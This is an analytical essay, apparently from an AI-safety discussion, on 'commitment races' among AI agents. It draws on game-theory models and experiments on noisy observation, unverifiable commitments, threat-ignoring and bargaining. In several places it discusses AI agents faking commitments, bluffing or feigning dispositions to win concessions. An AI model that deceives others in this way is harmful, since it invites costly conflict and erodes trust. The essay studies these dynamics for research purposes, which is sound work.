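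Greinecker and colleagues require each player to respond sensibly even to unexpected events, a condition known as sequential equilibrium. They prove that if the band is narrow enough, the leader gets almost the full first-mover payoff in every such equilibrium. The leader must still randomise, because it would otherwise be tempted to make small cuts that stay within the band. This result avoids the problem of choosing among equilibria, but it depends on ruling out large errors. A check with only two answers, "bound" and "not bound", cannot rule them out if either answer may be wrong.

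Followers can also learn from a leader's record. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a leader that commits to a mixed strategy when the follower sees only a limited number of past moves. They find that in most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, the ideal mixed commitment fails under even slight uncertainty. A slightly adjusted commitment, however, approaches the ideal payoff as the follower sees more moves.

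In Bagwell's example, a leader that could commit to expanding exactly half the time would get 5.5, because the follower would be just willing to cut back. A few unlucky observations would change the follower's mind and reduce the leader's payoff to 3.5. If the leader expands 60 per cent of the time instead, it gets only 0.1 less when the follower cuts back, and has a margin of safety against such observations.

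### What noise does in Chicken

Bagwell's leader has a motive to abandon its move, because it would rather not make the move if the follower is going to cut back anyway. An agent that holds out in Chicken has no such motive. In the game for dividing ten, A holding out and B conceding is already an equilibrium when neither agent can see the other's choice, so noise cannot remove it.

But noise also allows the opposite outcome, in which B holds out whatever it hears and A concedes. Perfect observation rules this out, so whoever moves first wins. With noise, B can dismiss a report that A is holding out as a mistake, so in theory even a slight error rate is enough to make the winner uncertain. Both agents may then hold out, A because it expects B to believe the report and B because it expects A to concede.

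A small error rate in B's check rarely gives B a good reason to resist, because B would already have to be very confident that A will back down. B should concede if it thinks A is at least 60 per cent likely to hold out. If a 99 per cent accurate check reports that A is holding out, B should dismiss the report only if it had previously put the chance of this below 1.5 per cent. With a 90 per cent accurate check, the threshold is about 14 per cent.

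### How people respond to noisy signals

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction in 1998 with a game that closely resembles the two-by-two example. A leader that expanded earned 4.80 German marks if the follower cut back and 1.60 if it didn't. If both stayed put, the leader earned 3.20. They assigned 40 economics students to each of three error rates: zero, 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip that determined whether the signal on the outside was true. Students played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Another 22 students played ten rounds with a 10 per cent error rate.

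| Error rate and rounds | Leaders who expanded, first round | Leaders who expanded, last round | First-mover outcome, all rounds | Both stayed put, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium requires followers to ignore a signal that the leader has expanded and keep their own move unchanged. In the noisy games, they did so in only 16 of 212 cases. Huck and Müller concluded that followers mostly treated the signal as the leader's actual move, and that leaders learned to exploit this. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), likewise reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

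The experiment is stronger evidence against Bagwell's prediction than for van Damme and Hurkens's alternative. Their mixed equilibrium differs from one in which followers simply trust the signal mainly in how followers respond when it indicates that the leader stayed put, and this signal was rare once leaders had experience. Huck and Müller could not reject the mixed equilibrium for leaders in the final round, but followers' choices fitted it only if one allowed for occasional mistakes.

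First-round behavior supports Bagwell's argument more. With a 10 per cent error rate, most leaders began by staying put, which matters for encounters that agents cannot rehearse. However, leaders can also stay put out of caution, without following Bagwell's reasoning. In the ten-round session, two players stayed put almost throughout because they thought it less risky.

In *Noisy leadership*, Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006) ran duopoly experiments in which followers saw the leader's output perfectly or not at all. According to Hildenbrand, they gave players a 20-by-20 table of payoffs instead of a two-by-two one. As theory predicts, leaders did better when followers were more likely to see their move, but the effect was weak and the leaders' advantage was smaller than predicted. Followers who didn't see the leader's output tried to predict it and responded well to their prediction. Those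 who saw it tended to produce slightly more than would have maximized their own profit, which Güth, Müller and Spiegel interpret as punishment for leaders who tried to take an unfair share.

Something other than noise may have held these leaders back. Hildenbrand notes that the results largely match those of experiments with perfect observation, where leaders also tend to produce less than theory predicts and followers more. Resentment of an unequal split lowers the reward for going first even when observation is perfect. AI agents might not share that resentment, so human experiments could understate how much a first mover would gain against them.

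### Moves that nobody sees

Moving first can help even when the second player can't see the move. Economists use the term "virtual observability" for players' tendency to treat an earlier, unseen move as if they had seen it. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) reviews evidence dating back to a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Players who chose simultaneously seemed to choose at random. When they knew that one of them had gone first, they tended to settle on the first mover's preferred outcome, even though the second player had not seen the choice.

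Capra and colleagues then tested games with only one equilibrium. Between September and November 2025, 108 participants played four games without feedback. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 4 and 8 units. The lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 1, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 1. Each wants to undercut the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4. If a first mover imagined that the second could see and undercut any claim, the penalty would seem unavoidable, so the first mover would claim 8.

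First movers instead claimed less, averaging 5.57 compared with 6.14 for second movers, and 37 per cent of them chose 4, compared with 15 per cent of second movers. Capra and colleagues suggest that going first made people think harder about strategy. In a trust game, the order of moves had no detectable effect. Investors put in 1.94 units when they moved first and 1.98 when they moved second.

Chicken has several equilibria, so the earlier coordination experiments are the better guide to it. They weaken the optimistic argument, which assumes that an agent gains nothing from a commitment its rival cannot verify. If the rival knows who moved first and gives way for that reason alone, agents still have a reason to hurry to commit. But this works only if the rival can trust the order of moves, and an agent that can fake a commitment may also be able to fake its date.

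The experiments suggest that modest noise leaves much of the first mover's advantage in place. In theory, noise can destroy the advantage, but only if players settle on the equilibrium in which followers ignore what they see. An AI agent that trusts its deductions about a rival more than its observations might behave like Bagwell's follower. An agent that takes a mostly reliable signal at face value, as the students did, would reward rivals for committing first.

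### Errors and lies

In all of these models, a leader has already acted, and a follower sees the action imperfectly or not at all. None of them covers an agent that falsely claims to be bound. Unlike Bagwell's leader, such an agent can influence the follower's error by choosing evidence to mislead it, and can still back down.

We can still adapt the example to include deception. Expansion is worthwhile only if reports of expansion are at least 50 percentage points more common when the leader has expanded than when it hasn't. A 99 per cent accurate report easily meets this condition, with a gap of 98 points. But suppose real expansion always produces a convincing report, and leaders who haven't expanded can fake one 60 per cent of the time. The gap then falls to 40 points, and the only equilibrium left is the one in which the leader has no advantage. The optimistic argument depends on leaders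 always being able to fake the report, which makes the gap zero.

An error rate measured on agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone may be a poor predictor of how a check will affect a race. In this example, a check that mistakes 1 per cent of honest, unbound agents for bound ones preserves most of the first-mover advantage, but the advantage disappears if agents learn to fool the check more than half the time.

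## Refusing to look at a rival's commitments

In the optimistic argument, agents ignore claims of commitment because the claims contain no information. An agent might also try to ignore commitments that it could verify. If its rivals could count on it to do so, they would gain nothing by binding themselves and would have no reason to race to commit, even with good verification. But ignoring a real commitment leads to a clash, so it isn't harmless in the way that ignoring an empty claim is.

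### Blindfolds in Chicken

The commenter who raised the problem of communication under *The Commitment Races problem* also suggested a defence. A driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold. The other driver may still throw out the steering wheel, but the blindfolded driver won't see this and so won't swerve because of it. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to remove the wheel. The commenter then added a laser scanner that beeps to tell the driver whether the other car has swerved. With a blindfold and a scanner each, the two drivers would be back to ordinary Chicken, but with both steering wheels in place. (Schelling, too, saw that a bargainer can gain by being unreachable.)

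Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a scanner loses to a blindfolded driver without one. The driver with the scanner learns that the other car is still coming and so has a reason to swerve, while the other driver gets no such warning. The better choice depends on what each driver expects the other to use. If each expects the other to have a scanner, both may go without one and crash. Kokotajlo concluded that refusing to look is rather like making a commitment.

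The game for dividing ten supports him. Suppose an agent that refuses to look always holds out, an agent that looks gives way to it, and two agents that look split evenly. The payoffs are then the same as in the original race, with refusing to look in place of binding oneself. If each agent thinks the other is as likely to look as not, both will refuse to look and both will get 0.

The commenter answered that a blindfolded driver can still swerve and, acting on prior beliefs, may well do so out of caution. Going without a scanner also puts no pressure on the other driver unless that driver knows about it. Both points are correct, but they show that a refusal to look, like any other commitment, works only if it is binding and the other driver knows about it and believes it.

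This leads to a regress. A throws out the steering wheel to influence B, so B puts on a blindfold. If A can see the blindfold, A has to adapt to B, so A would rather not look either. B then needs to announce the blindfold in a way that A cannot miss, and A needs a way to avoid the announcement. At every stage, an agent has the advantage if its rival can see what it has done and it doesn't look at what its rival has done, but both agents cannot be in that position at once.

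An agent that can lie freely about being bound can presumably also lie about refusing to look. B may say it isn't looking at A's commitments and then look, and if it sees a real one, it will want to concede. A may suspect this and bind itself anyway. This doesn't undermine the optimistic argument, because its agents would have nothing to see if they looked. But where real commitments are visible, an agent that merely says it will ignore them gives its rivals little reason to stop making them.

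### Parfit's threat-ignorers

An agent might do better to make its refusal a permanent and visible part of its character. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, a work of moral philosophy, considers what would happen if people could do this. He imagines people who are transparent, meaning that everyone can see their real dispositions. One of them would benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats to do what would be worse for both sides, but who apart from this, like the others, never does what they believe will be worse for them. The others would believe the threats and give in, so the threat-fulfiller could demand the largest share of any joint benefit, or even make slaves of them.

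Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores threats even when doing so is disastrous. A threat-fulfiller who can see this disposition won't make a threat, because they would have to carry it out and suffer the consequences.

Parfit tests the idea with a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb that will explode unless its owner regularly dials a secret number, and uses it to force the other to work as a slave. The slave manages to become a threat-ignorer, which ends the slavery. Then the bomb's owner momentarily forgets this and repeats the usual threat to get a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it in the end.

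Whether refusal is the better choice therefore depends on how often rivals make mistakes. In the game for dividing ten, suppose agents split evenly when nobody makes a threat. An agent that always yields gets 2 from a threat-fulfiller. A transparent threat-ignorer gets 5 unless the rival threatens it by mistake, in which case it gets 0. Ignoring threats is better if rivals make this mistake less than 60 per cent of the time. If a clash gives each side −92 instead of 0, the mistake rate must stay below about 3 per cent.

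The story also depends on transparency. Parfit returned to the case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) to test the philosopher David Gauthier's view that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Parfit observes that it would be best to appear to have such dispositions while remaining prudent. He sets this option aside only because Gauthier holds that people can read one another too easily for the deception to work.

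AI agents that can fake their dispositions could pretend to ignore threats. A threat-fulfiller would then have to guess how many of its rivals really ignore them. If the share is *i*, a threat earns it 8(1 − *i*) on average, compared with 5 from an even split, so it will make threats unless at least 37.5 per cent of its rivals are real threat-ignorers. If a clash gives it −92 instead of 0, a share of 3 per cent is enough to deter it. A few real threat-ignorers could thus protect many pretenders when the stakes are high, but only if threateners know that the real ones exist. If a threatener made a mistake, the real threat-ignorers would suffer the clash and the pretenders would not.

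### Giving way slightly too rarely

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a less drastic kind of refusal in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He used the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount a fair offer would have brought. This is true regardless of whether or when the proposer committed to the demand.

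The same rule covers larger demands:

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Chance that both get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | 17% |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | 29% |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 | 37.5% |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | 44% |

The policy would remove the reward for committing first even if agents could verify each other's commitments perfectly, a case the optimistic argument does not cover. The responder also gives up less than under Parfit's policy, since it often gets something from a proposer that cannot back down. If each side loses 92 in a clash, a responder facing a demand for 8 out of 10 can give way nearly 97 per cent of the time and still leave the proposer slightly worse off than an even split would.

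But the policy works less well when rivals can bluff. A bluffer that retreats when refused gets 2, so bluffing is worthwhile if the responder gives way more than half the time (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5). This is true however terrible a clash would be, because the bluffer always retreats before one happens. A responder that can't tell bluffers from bound agents can either give way 97 per cent of the time, which removes the reward for binding but lets almost every bluff succeed, or give way just under half the time, which stops the bluffing but leads to a clash in about half of its encounters with bound agents. In a high-stakes game the first option is far safer, and it still gives nobody a reason to race.

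In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) described an earlier version of this policy for agents that honestly disagree about fairness. In his example, two agents get 12 each if they cooperate for four rounds and 8 each if they never do. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, and the second thinks a fair deal gives it 13 and the first agent 11. If the first agent accepted that deal, it would encourage others to adopt slanted ideas of fairness. It can instead accept a deal that gives it 10 and the second agent 11. Both then get more than 8, but the second gets less than the 12 it would have got from an even split.

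This would help in the dispute that worried Kokotajlo, where one AI follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and claims 6⅔ units of computing power, and the other follows Nash and thinks 5 each is fair. If the second AI accepts the claim slightly less than three-quarters of the time, the first can expect just under 5 units on average. The two would still fail to agree in about a quarter of encounters, rather than going to war every time.

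### Rivals that committed without expecting this policy

Kokotajlo accepted most of this. He replied that his post was about consequentialists in a narrow sense, and that Yudkowsky's responder isn't one, since it sometimes turns down money to influence what proposers do. He expected agents worth calling rational to handle such cases well, but was not confident that the AGIs people actually build will. The standard theories of rational choice that experts would recommend today are consequentialist in his sense, and an AI might adopt one of them early on, before it knows better.

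Others doubted that the policy would work even for very capable agents. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) discusses what he calls the "Fair Policy": make a fair demand, and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if a rival chooses its own policy as the best response to it, and he sees no reason to be confident of either. An agent with the Fair Policy deliberately avoids adapting to its rival, so it should not be too sure that the rival will adapt to it. The rival may have already committed to an unconditional demand because it reasoned that many agents give in to such demands.

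The Ultimatum game supports this. Suppose 30 of every 100 responders accept anything and the other 70 follow Yudkowsky's policy. A proposer that demands $9 gets the full $9 from the 30 and an average of almost $5 from the 70, or about $6.20 overall, which is more than the $5 from an even split. To prevent this, the 70 would have to accept the demand less than 37 per cent of the time instead of 56 per cent, and so lose even more deals. If over 56 per cent of responders accept anything, the demand earns more than an even split even if all the others refuse it.

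A proposer that is wrong about these shares can still cause harm. If it wrongly believes that most responders will give in, binding itself to demand $9 is reasonable given that belief, but it then gets nothing in at least 44 per cent of its encounters with agents that follow the policy. DiGiovanni made a similar point in reply to Kokotajlo, arguing that an agent that harms itself by carrying out a threat isn't necessarily stupid, because it may have expected to benefit when it made the commitment.

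Another commenter argued that a rival could also use Yudkowsky's method, penalising any agent whose idea of a fair share differs from its own and so giving that agent a reason to change its idea. Each side would then be trying to make the other adapt. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would choose strategies that don't reward an opponent for trying to outmanoeuvre them. The commenter responded that this is already a view about fairness, and asked why most superintelligent agents should share it. Yudkowsky acknowledged a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

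The method of stepping down through less and less attractive deals can also invite more aggressive demands. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, "Clippy", that is confident an aligned AI, "Friendly", will back down. If Clippy agrees to the method, Friendly will know that a disagreement can no longer lead to a terrible conflict, and may demand more. Clippy therefore declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined. DiGiovanni expects this to be harder than checking other commitments. It may be impossible where agents can freely fake commitments, so the conditions that weaken threats would also weaken this method.

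Still, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, though he objects to treating this as guaranteed. More agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so unfair demands are riskier.

### When agents simulate each other

In the cases so far, agents have learned about commitments from messages or by watching. An advanced AI might instead run a copy of its rival's program, or reason about the rival closely enough to predict it. *The Commitment Races problem* holds that bluffing is impossible in this setting, which removes the first premise of the optimistic argument. A rival that can follow an agent's reasoning can tell whether the agent would back down. An agent therefore gets the payoff of 8 only if it is really bound, and binding itself early is again an advantage.

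The commenter who proposed the blindfold thought that refusing to look would work even better here, since an agent can choose not to simulate its rival. Kokotajlo answered that such an agent learns nothing about its rival's commitments, but the rival can still simulate it and see that it has stopped looking. Each driver in the regress of blindfolds wanted to be in that agent's position, and simulation makes the position easier to reach because the agent doesn't need to announce its refusal.

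The more capable agent can therefore lose. If A can predict B but B cannot predict A, B can commit to holding out, and A will foresee this and settle for 2. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong, since an agent should not win merely because it is less capable. Kokotajlo accepts the result for agents that always give way to a commitment they know about.

Refusing to look does not help if both agents do it. Some theorists recommend "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned about their rival. This protects them from a rival's early commitments. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that when both agents are updateless and avoid learning each other's demands, they are playing simultaneous Chicken again. Each holds out if it expects the other to yield, and nothing prevents both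 from expecting that.

All this depends on how accurate the simulation is. If A's model of B leaves out the part that determines whether B will back down, B can once again bluff. Full mutual simulation is thus the clearest case where the optimistic argument fails, but it requires far more than one agent inspecting another's code.

### Whether an agent can look away for long enough

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that even agents that can simulate each other need not hurry, because they face only two deadlines. An agent must choose its commitment before it simulates its rivals and reads theirs, and it must not use so much computing power in choosing that its rivals can no longer simulate it. It can therefore refuse to look at their commitments until it has finished thinking. Agents that bind themselves early, which the post calls "rocks with ultimatums",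 gain nothing by it if nobody looks at them until everyone has chosen. The post also argued that refusing to look should be easy, because real agents are the products of long and complex histories such as evolution, which nobody would simulate by accident.

The author soon became less sure. In a note dated 13 April 2025, the author wrote that the argument requires both sides to think clearly about their commitments without "accidentally" imagining each other too accurately, and gave it a 75 per cent chance of working. The risk seems real, since it is hard to think about which demands will succeed without thinking about who will receive them. Kokotajlo suggested a similar precaution, in which an AI keeps learning and reasoning but postpones detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to. He offered it as one tool among several, and it depends on the AI recognising such thoughts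 before finishing them.

The more serious flaw, which the author reported on 16 April, is the exception for rocks that bound themselves before they could know about it. Yielding to such rocks seems to encourage nobody, but the post rightly limits this claim to the first round of dealings. Suppose ordinary agents split evenly with each other and yield to such rocks, and developers copy whichever agents earn the most. Rocks earn more than ordinary agents until they make up 60 per cent of the population. By then 36 per cent of encounters are between two rocks, and all of those end in a clash. The original race between agents that habitually split evenly produced the same figures, but here no agent has to decide to race.

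After finding the flaw, the author thought that the reader who favoured refusing all rocks, to punish whoever made them, might be closer to the truth. This policy can deter agents from becoming rocks only if they can foresee the refusal, even when they are too simple to simulate the agent that refuses. The author at first thought this impossible, but then allowed that a complex mind may make decisions using simple rules that a simpler mind can imagine. The author still stood by the graduated penalty from the original proposal.

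Yudkowsky's policy ignores how rocks came about, so it might handle them better than the exception does. If ordinary agents give way to every rock 62 per cent of the time, a rock gets slightly less than 5 from each of them and nothing from other rocks. Ordinary agents get 5 from each other and about 1.24 from a rock, so they always do better than rocks, and developers have no reason to copy the rocks. But this result also depends on nearly every agent following the policy. If 30 per cent of ordinary agents always yield instead, a rock averages almost 5.9 from ordinary agents, which makes binding early advantageous again.

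## What happens when attempts to commit sometimes fail

An agent's attempt to bind itself may fail because a court refuses to enforce its contract, or because its developer overrides a rule the agent wrote into its own code. In Bagwell's game, noise distorts what the follower sees of a commitment, whereas here other agents doubt whether the commitment will hold. The agent making the commitment may share that doubt when it announces a demand.

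Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, quote Schelling's example of a union that wants a wage of $2 and expects the employer to offer $1.60. Union officials persuade the members that the employer could pay $2, and that negotiators who get much less may be incompetent. The negotiators then can't accept a low offer without risking their positions. But they can't know in advance how angry the members will be, and the employer may be trying something similar. Schelling argued that when both sides try to commit this way at the same time, they can reach an impasse that neither wanted.

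Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modeled the argument formally. Two bargainers choose at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each decides whether to back down. Backing down carries a penalty, and each bargainer learns only its own. Crawford found that peaceful outcomes typically exist when high penalties are likely, but when high penalties are unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of a clash.

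Counterintuitively, agents may demand more when their demands are less likely to bind them. A simplified version of the model in Dutta (2011), *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, shows why. Suppose two agents each plan to demand 5 out of 10, and any demand has a 20 per cent chance of binding the agent that makes it. If A asks for 6 instead, both agents are bound 4 per cent of the time, and A gets nothing. In the other 96 per cent of cases A gets between 5 and 6, because an unbound B backs down and an unbound A can settle for what B offered. A's average is 5.28, so it does better by asking for 6. If demands bind 60 per cent of the time, asking for 6 brings A only 3.52 on average, so it does better by asking for 5. Dutta shows that every equilibrium involves clashes when the chance of being bound is below one half.

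### A commitment that succeeds with a known probability

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) reached a starker result with a different model. Two agents bargaining over a surplus choose at the same time whether to stay flexible or to try to commit to a share, at a small cost *c*. Each attempt has an independent probability *q* of binding the agent to its demand. An agent whose attempt fails is as flexible as one that never tried. A bound agent gets its demand from a flexible one, and two flexible agents divide the surplus in some standard way. Two bound agents with incompatible demands get nothing.

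Ellingsen and Miettinen solved the model by deleting strictly dominated strategies, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the rival does. Each deletion narrows what a rival might do, which can make further strategies dominated. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, spells out the steps for commitments that never fail. Suppose the surplus is 10, flexible agents get 5 each, and an attempt costs 0.1:

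1. Staying flexible beats committing to 5 or less. A flexible agent gets at least as much and saves the 0.1.
2. Rivals will therefore commit only to more than 5, and two such demands are always incompatible. Committing to 8 is now worse than a gamble that commits to all 10 with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise stays flexible. Against a flexible rival, the gamble brings 8.92 instead of 7.9. Against a bound one, it loses at most 0.08 instead of 0.1.
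3. The same reasoning rules out every other demand between 5 and 10, so an agent either stays flexible or commits to everything.

If attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them, one agent commits to demanding all 10 and the other stays flexible and gets nothing. In the third, each agent commits 98 per cent of the time, they clash in 96 per cent of encounters, and each has an expected payoff of 0.1. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded in an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, that a very unequal authority relationship is the only alternative to costly conflict.

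If attempts sometimes fail, the two one-sided outcomes disappear. Suppose B tries to commit to everything. If B succeeds, A gets nothing whether or not A is bound. If B fails, A gets 5 by being flexible and 10 by being bound. By trying to commit, A therefore gains 5 with probability *q*(1 − *q*), so trying is worthwhile whenever 5*q*(1 − *q*) exceeds the cost. It is worth even more against a flexible rival. With a cost of 0.1, both agents will try at any success rate between about 2 and 98 per cent. This is the only outcome that survives, and they clash whenever both succeed, with probability *q*²:

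| Success rate *q* | Both bound (clash) | Only one bound | Neither bound | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 3.65 |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% | 4.85 |

A little unreliability is therefore harmful. An agent gains nothing by committing if its rival is certain to be bound. If the rival's attempt might fail, the agent can gain by committing too, and so can the rival. But very unreliable commitments are nearly harmless. Both agents still try to take everything, but in the bottom row they usually both fail and split evenly. If developers had to choose between devices that work 90 per cent of the time and ones that work 10 per cent of the time, both sides would do better with the 10 per cent devices.

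The result also depends on a clash being no worse than surrender. An agent facing a demand for all 10 risks only the small cost of trying to bind itself. In the earlier game for dividing ten, an agent that concedes to a bound rival keeps 2, which it would lose in a clash. If unbound agents split evenly and attempts are free, both agents always try to bind themselves only when *q* is below 60 per cent. Above that, they try less often, and the clash rate stays at 36 per cent. If a clash leaves each side with −92, the cut-off falls to about 3 per cent, and agents that judge the odds correctly clash about once in a thousand encounters. So the 81 per cent in the table is a better estimate for failed deals than for wars.

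### What each side knows before the final move

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, an agent whose attempt fails gives way automatically, so no agent has to judge whether its rival is bluffing. Dutta classes the model as one of symmetric information, in which neither side knows anything that the other doesn't. The model suits a commitment that is uncertain when an agent makes it but plain to everyone afterwards, such as a contract that a court upholds or strikes down before the talks end. With an unverifiable commitment, a rival must choose its reply without knowing whether the attempt succeeded, so the model doesn't fit.

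Crawford's model comes closer, because each side learns only how much it would itself lose by backing down, and this changes what agents can demand. Suppose both have demanded all 10 and each has a 50 per cent chance of being bound. An unbound agent gets nothing from a bound rival, whatever it does. If the rival is unbound and gives way, the agent gets 10 by holding out and only 5 by giving way too. Unbound agents would therefore rather hold out, and Dutta notes that it cannot be an equilibrium in this model for both agents to demand everything.

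Each agent has to leave its rival enough to make conceding worthwhile. Dutta constructs an equilibrium in which each demands 5 + 5*q*, which is 7.5 in this example. If an unbound agent concedes, it gets 2.5 from a bound rival and 5 from an unbound one, for an average of 3.75. If it holds out, it gets 7.5 half the time, for the same average. So it is willing to concede, and clashes again occur only when both agents are bound, with probability *q*². Hiding the outcome of each attempt makes demands more moderate but doesn't make clashes rarer, at least in this equilibrium.

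Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* analyses the case most like an unverifiable commitment. A buyer and a seller each see that the other has tried to commit to a price, but not whether the attempt worked, and most attempts fail. Tatur proves that if the chance of success is small enough, both sides try to commit in every equilibrium without randomisation. They name slightly incompatible prices, and each then compromises unless its own commitment binds it. When two identical agents divide ten and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, they demand 5.5 each and usually settle on 5. They clash once in a hundred encounters, when both attempts succeed.

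Tatur's main example is the Greek debt talks of 2015. In May, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was "no possibility or chance" that his government would back down on pensions and labor. In July he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that violated almost all of the government's "red lines". Most observers had not expected Greece to stick to them. Tatur suggests that Tsipras drew them anyway to improve the starting point for a compromise. Similarly, in that year's German wage round, the union IG Metall asked for 5.5 per cent, employers offered 2.2, and they settled on 3.4. Both cases fit a pattern in which parties often make tough claims but rarely clash, though neither shows that any side was bound.

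In both Dutta's hidden-cost equilibrium and Tatur's, an unbound agent does as well as a bound one, because it expects to do equally well by conceding or holding out. Agents gain from making the tough demand, whether or not they are bound by it. This supports the optimistic argument's claim that agents have no reason to prefer a real commitment to a feigned one.

But the argument fails if rivals know how reliable each side's commitment device is. Tatur finds that the side whose attempts succeed more often gets the larger share, even when both success rates are tiny. If A's attempts succeed 2 per cent of the time and B's 1 per cent, A gets about two thirds of the surplus. Each side therefore has a reason to want a more reliable device, provided the other knows about it. If both raised their success rates to 50 per cent, they could split the surplus evenly, as they would with equally poor devices,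 but clash in a quarter of their encounters. The race would then be between developers, as it is when a developer binds a known share of its agents. This could be prevented only if developers could prove neither the quality of their devices nor the success of any single attempt.

### Why a failed attempt would make an agent back down

Dutta objects to Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumption that a bargainer whose attempt to commit fails must back down. A device such as a ruinous penalty for retreating can force a bargainer to stick to a demand, but in an earlier draft of the paper, Dutta asks why the device's failure should force a retreat. Without a penalty, the bargainer is free to choose, and would rather hold out if it sees its rival backing down. In Dutta's view, agents should be bound only when sticking to the demand is their best choice.

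This matters most when the cost of backing down can take any value between zero and more than the whole surplus. Suppose A demands 8 of the 10, B demands 7, and both then face the same cost, which they learn almost exactly. Backing down gives A 3 or B 2, minus the cost. If the cost is 2.5, A still gains by backing down but B doesn't, so A backs down. A's higher demand has strengthened B's commitment by leaving B too little to make backing down worthwhile. If the cost is below 2, either agent would gain by backing down. Dutta shows that slight uncertainty about the cost then leads the agent with the clearly higher demand to back down. Each agent therefore wants to demand a little less than its rival, which lowers the demands until they are compatible.

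In this version, clashes never occur in equilibrium as long as the agents don't choose their demands at random. If the two costs are independent, clashes are still impossible when high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution. Dutta's conclusion changes if the cost is always either zero or prohibitive. Clashes are then always possible in equilibrium, even if both sides know they will face the same cost, because an agent can no longer strengthen its rival's commitment by demanding slightly more.

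Which version fits an AI agent depends on how it binds itself. A financial penalty can be of any size, so Dutta's more hopeful result may apply. A rule in the agent's code either blocks retreat or doesn't, which is more like a cost of zero or infinity. The hopeful result also requires both sides to learn the costs of backing down before their final decision. Dutta's example is the Indian anti-corruption campaign led by Anna Hazare, where news coverage, polls and rallies showed both sides how much support each would lose by giving in, and the government backed down. Agents that cannot verify each other's commitments lack such evidence. The objection therefore weakens Ellingsen and Miettinen's result for visible commitments much more than Crawford's for hidden ones.

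In Dutta's 2024 model, the loss from conceding also depends on the demands. The model likewise predicts immediate agreement between bargainers who are familiar with each other and can renegotiate outcomes that would hurt both.

### Commitments that expire, precedents and larger groups

How much a clash destroys depends on how long the commitments last. "Tough Negotiations: Bilateral Bargaining with Durable Commitments" (2014) modifies the 2008 model so that commitments wear off at random and unbound negotiators can make new ones. Both sides start with incompatible demands and agree once one commitment lapses, so the clash only delays the deal. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms. Agents haggling over a delivery contract may lose a few hours this way.

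If commitments last only a single round, even the delay disappears. In Miettinen and Perea's model, two bargainers take turns making offers, and both choose a new minimum share before each offer. The proposer has no reason to commit, since it can adjust its offer to whatever the responder has committed to. Knowing this, the responder commits to the largest share the proposer would give up to avoid waiting another round. They agree at once, and the responder gets the larger share, about 53 per cent if each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent and many rounds are possible. Because both sides know who will propose, they don't struggle over who goes first.

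Precedents can also restrain demands. Pei studies two players who bargain repeatedly over new surpluses and whose commitments never fail. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they agreed on. When the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, in some equilibria both commit to demanding exactly half in almost every period. A player that stays flexible to avoid that small loss risks giving up the whole surplus now and setting a bad precedent for later. If they bargained only once, neither would commit to demanding less than the whole. Pei also finds less efficient equilibria, so repetition doesn't guarantee fair commitments.

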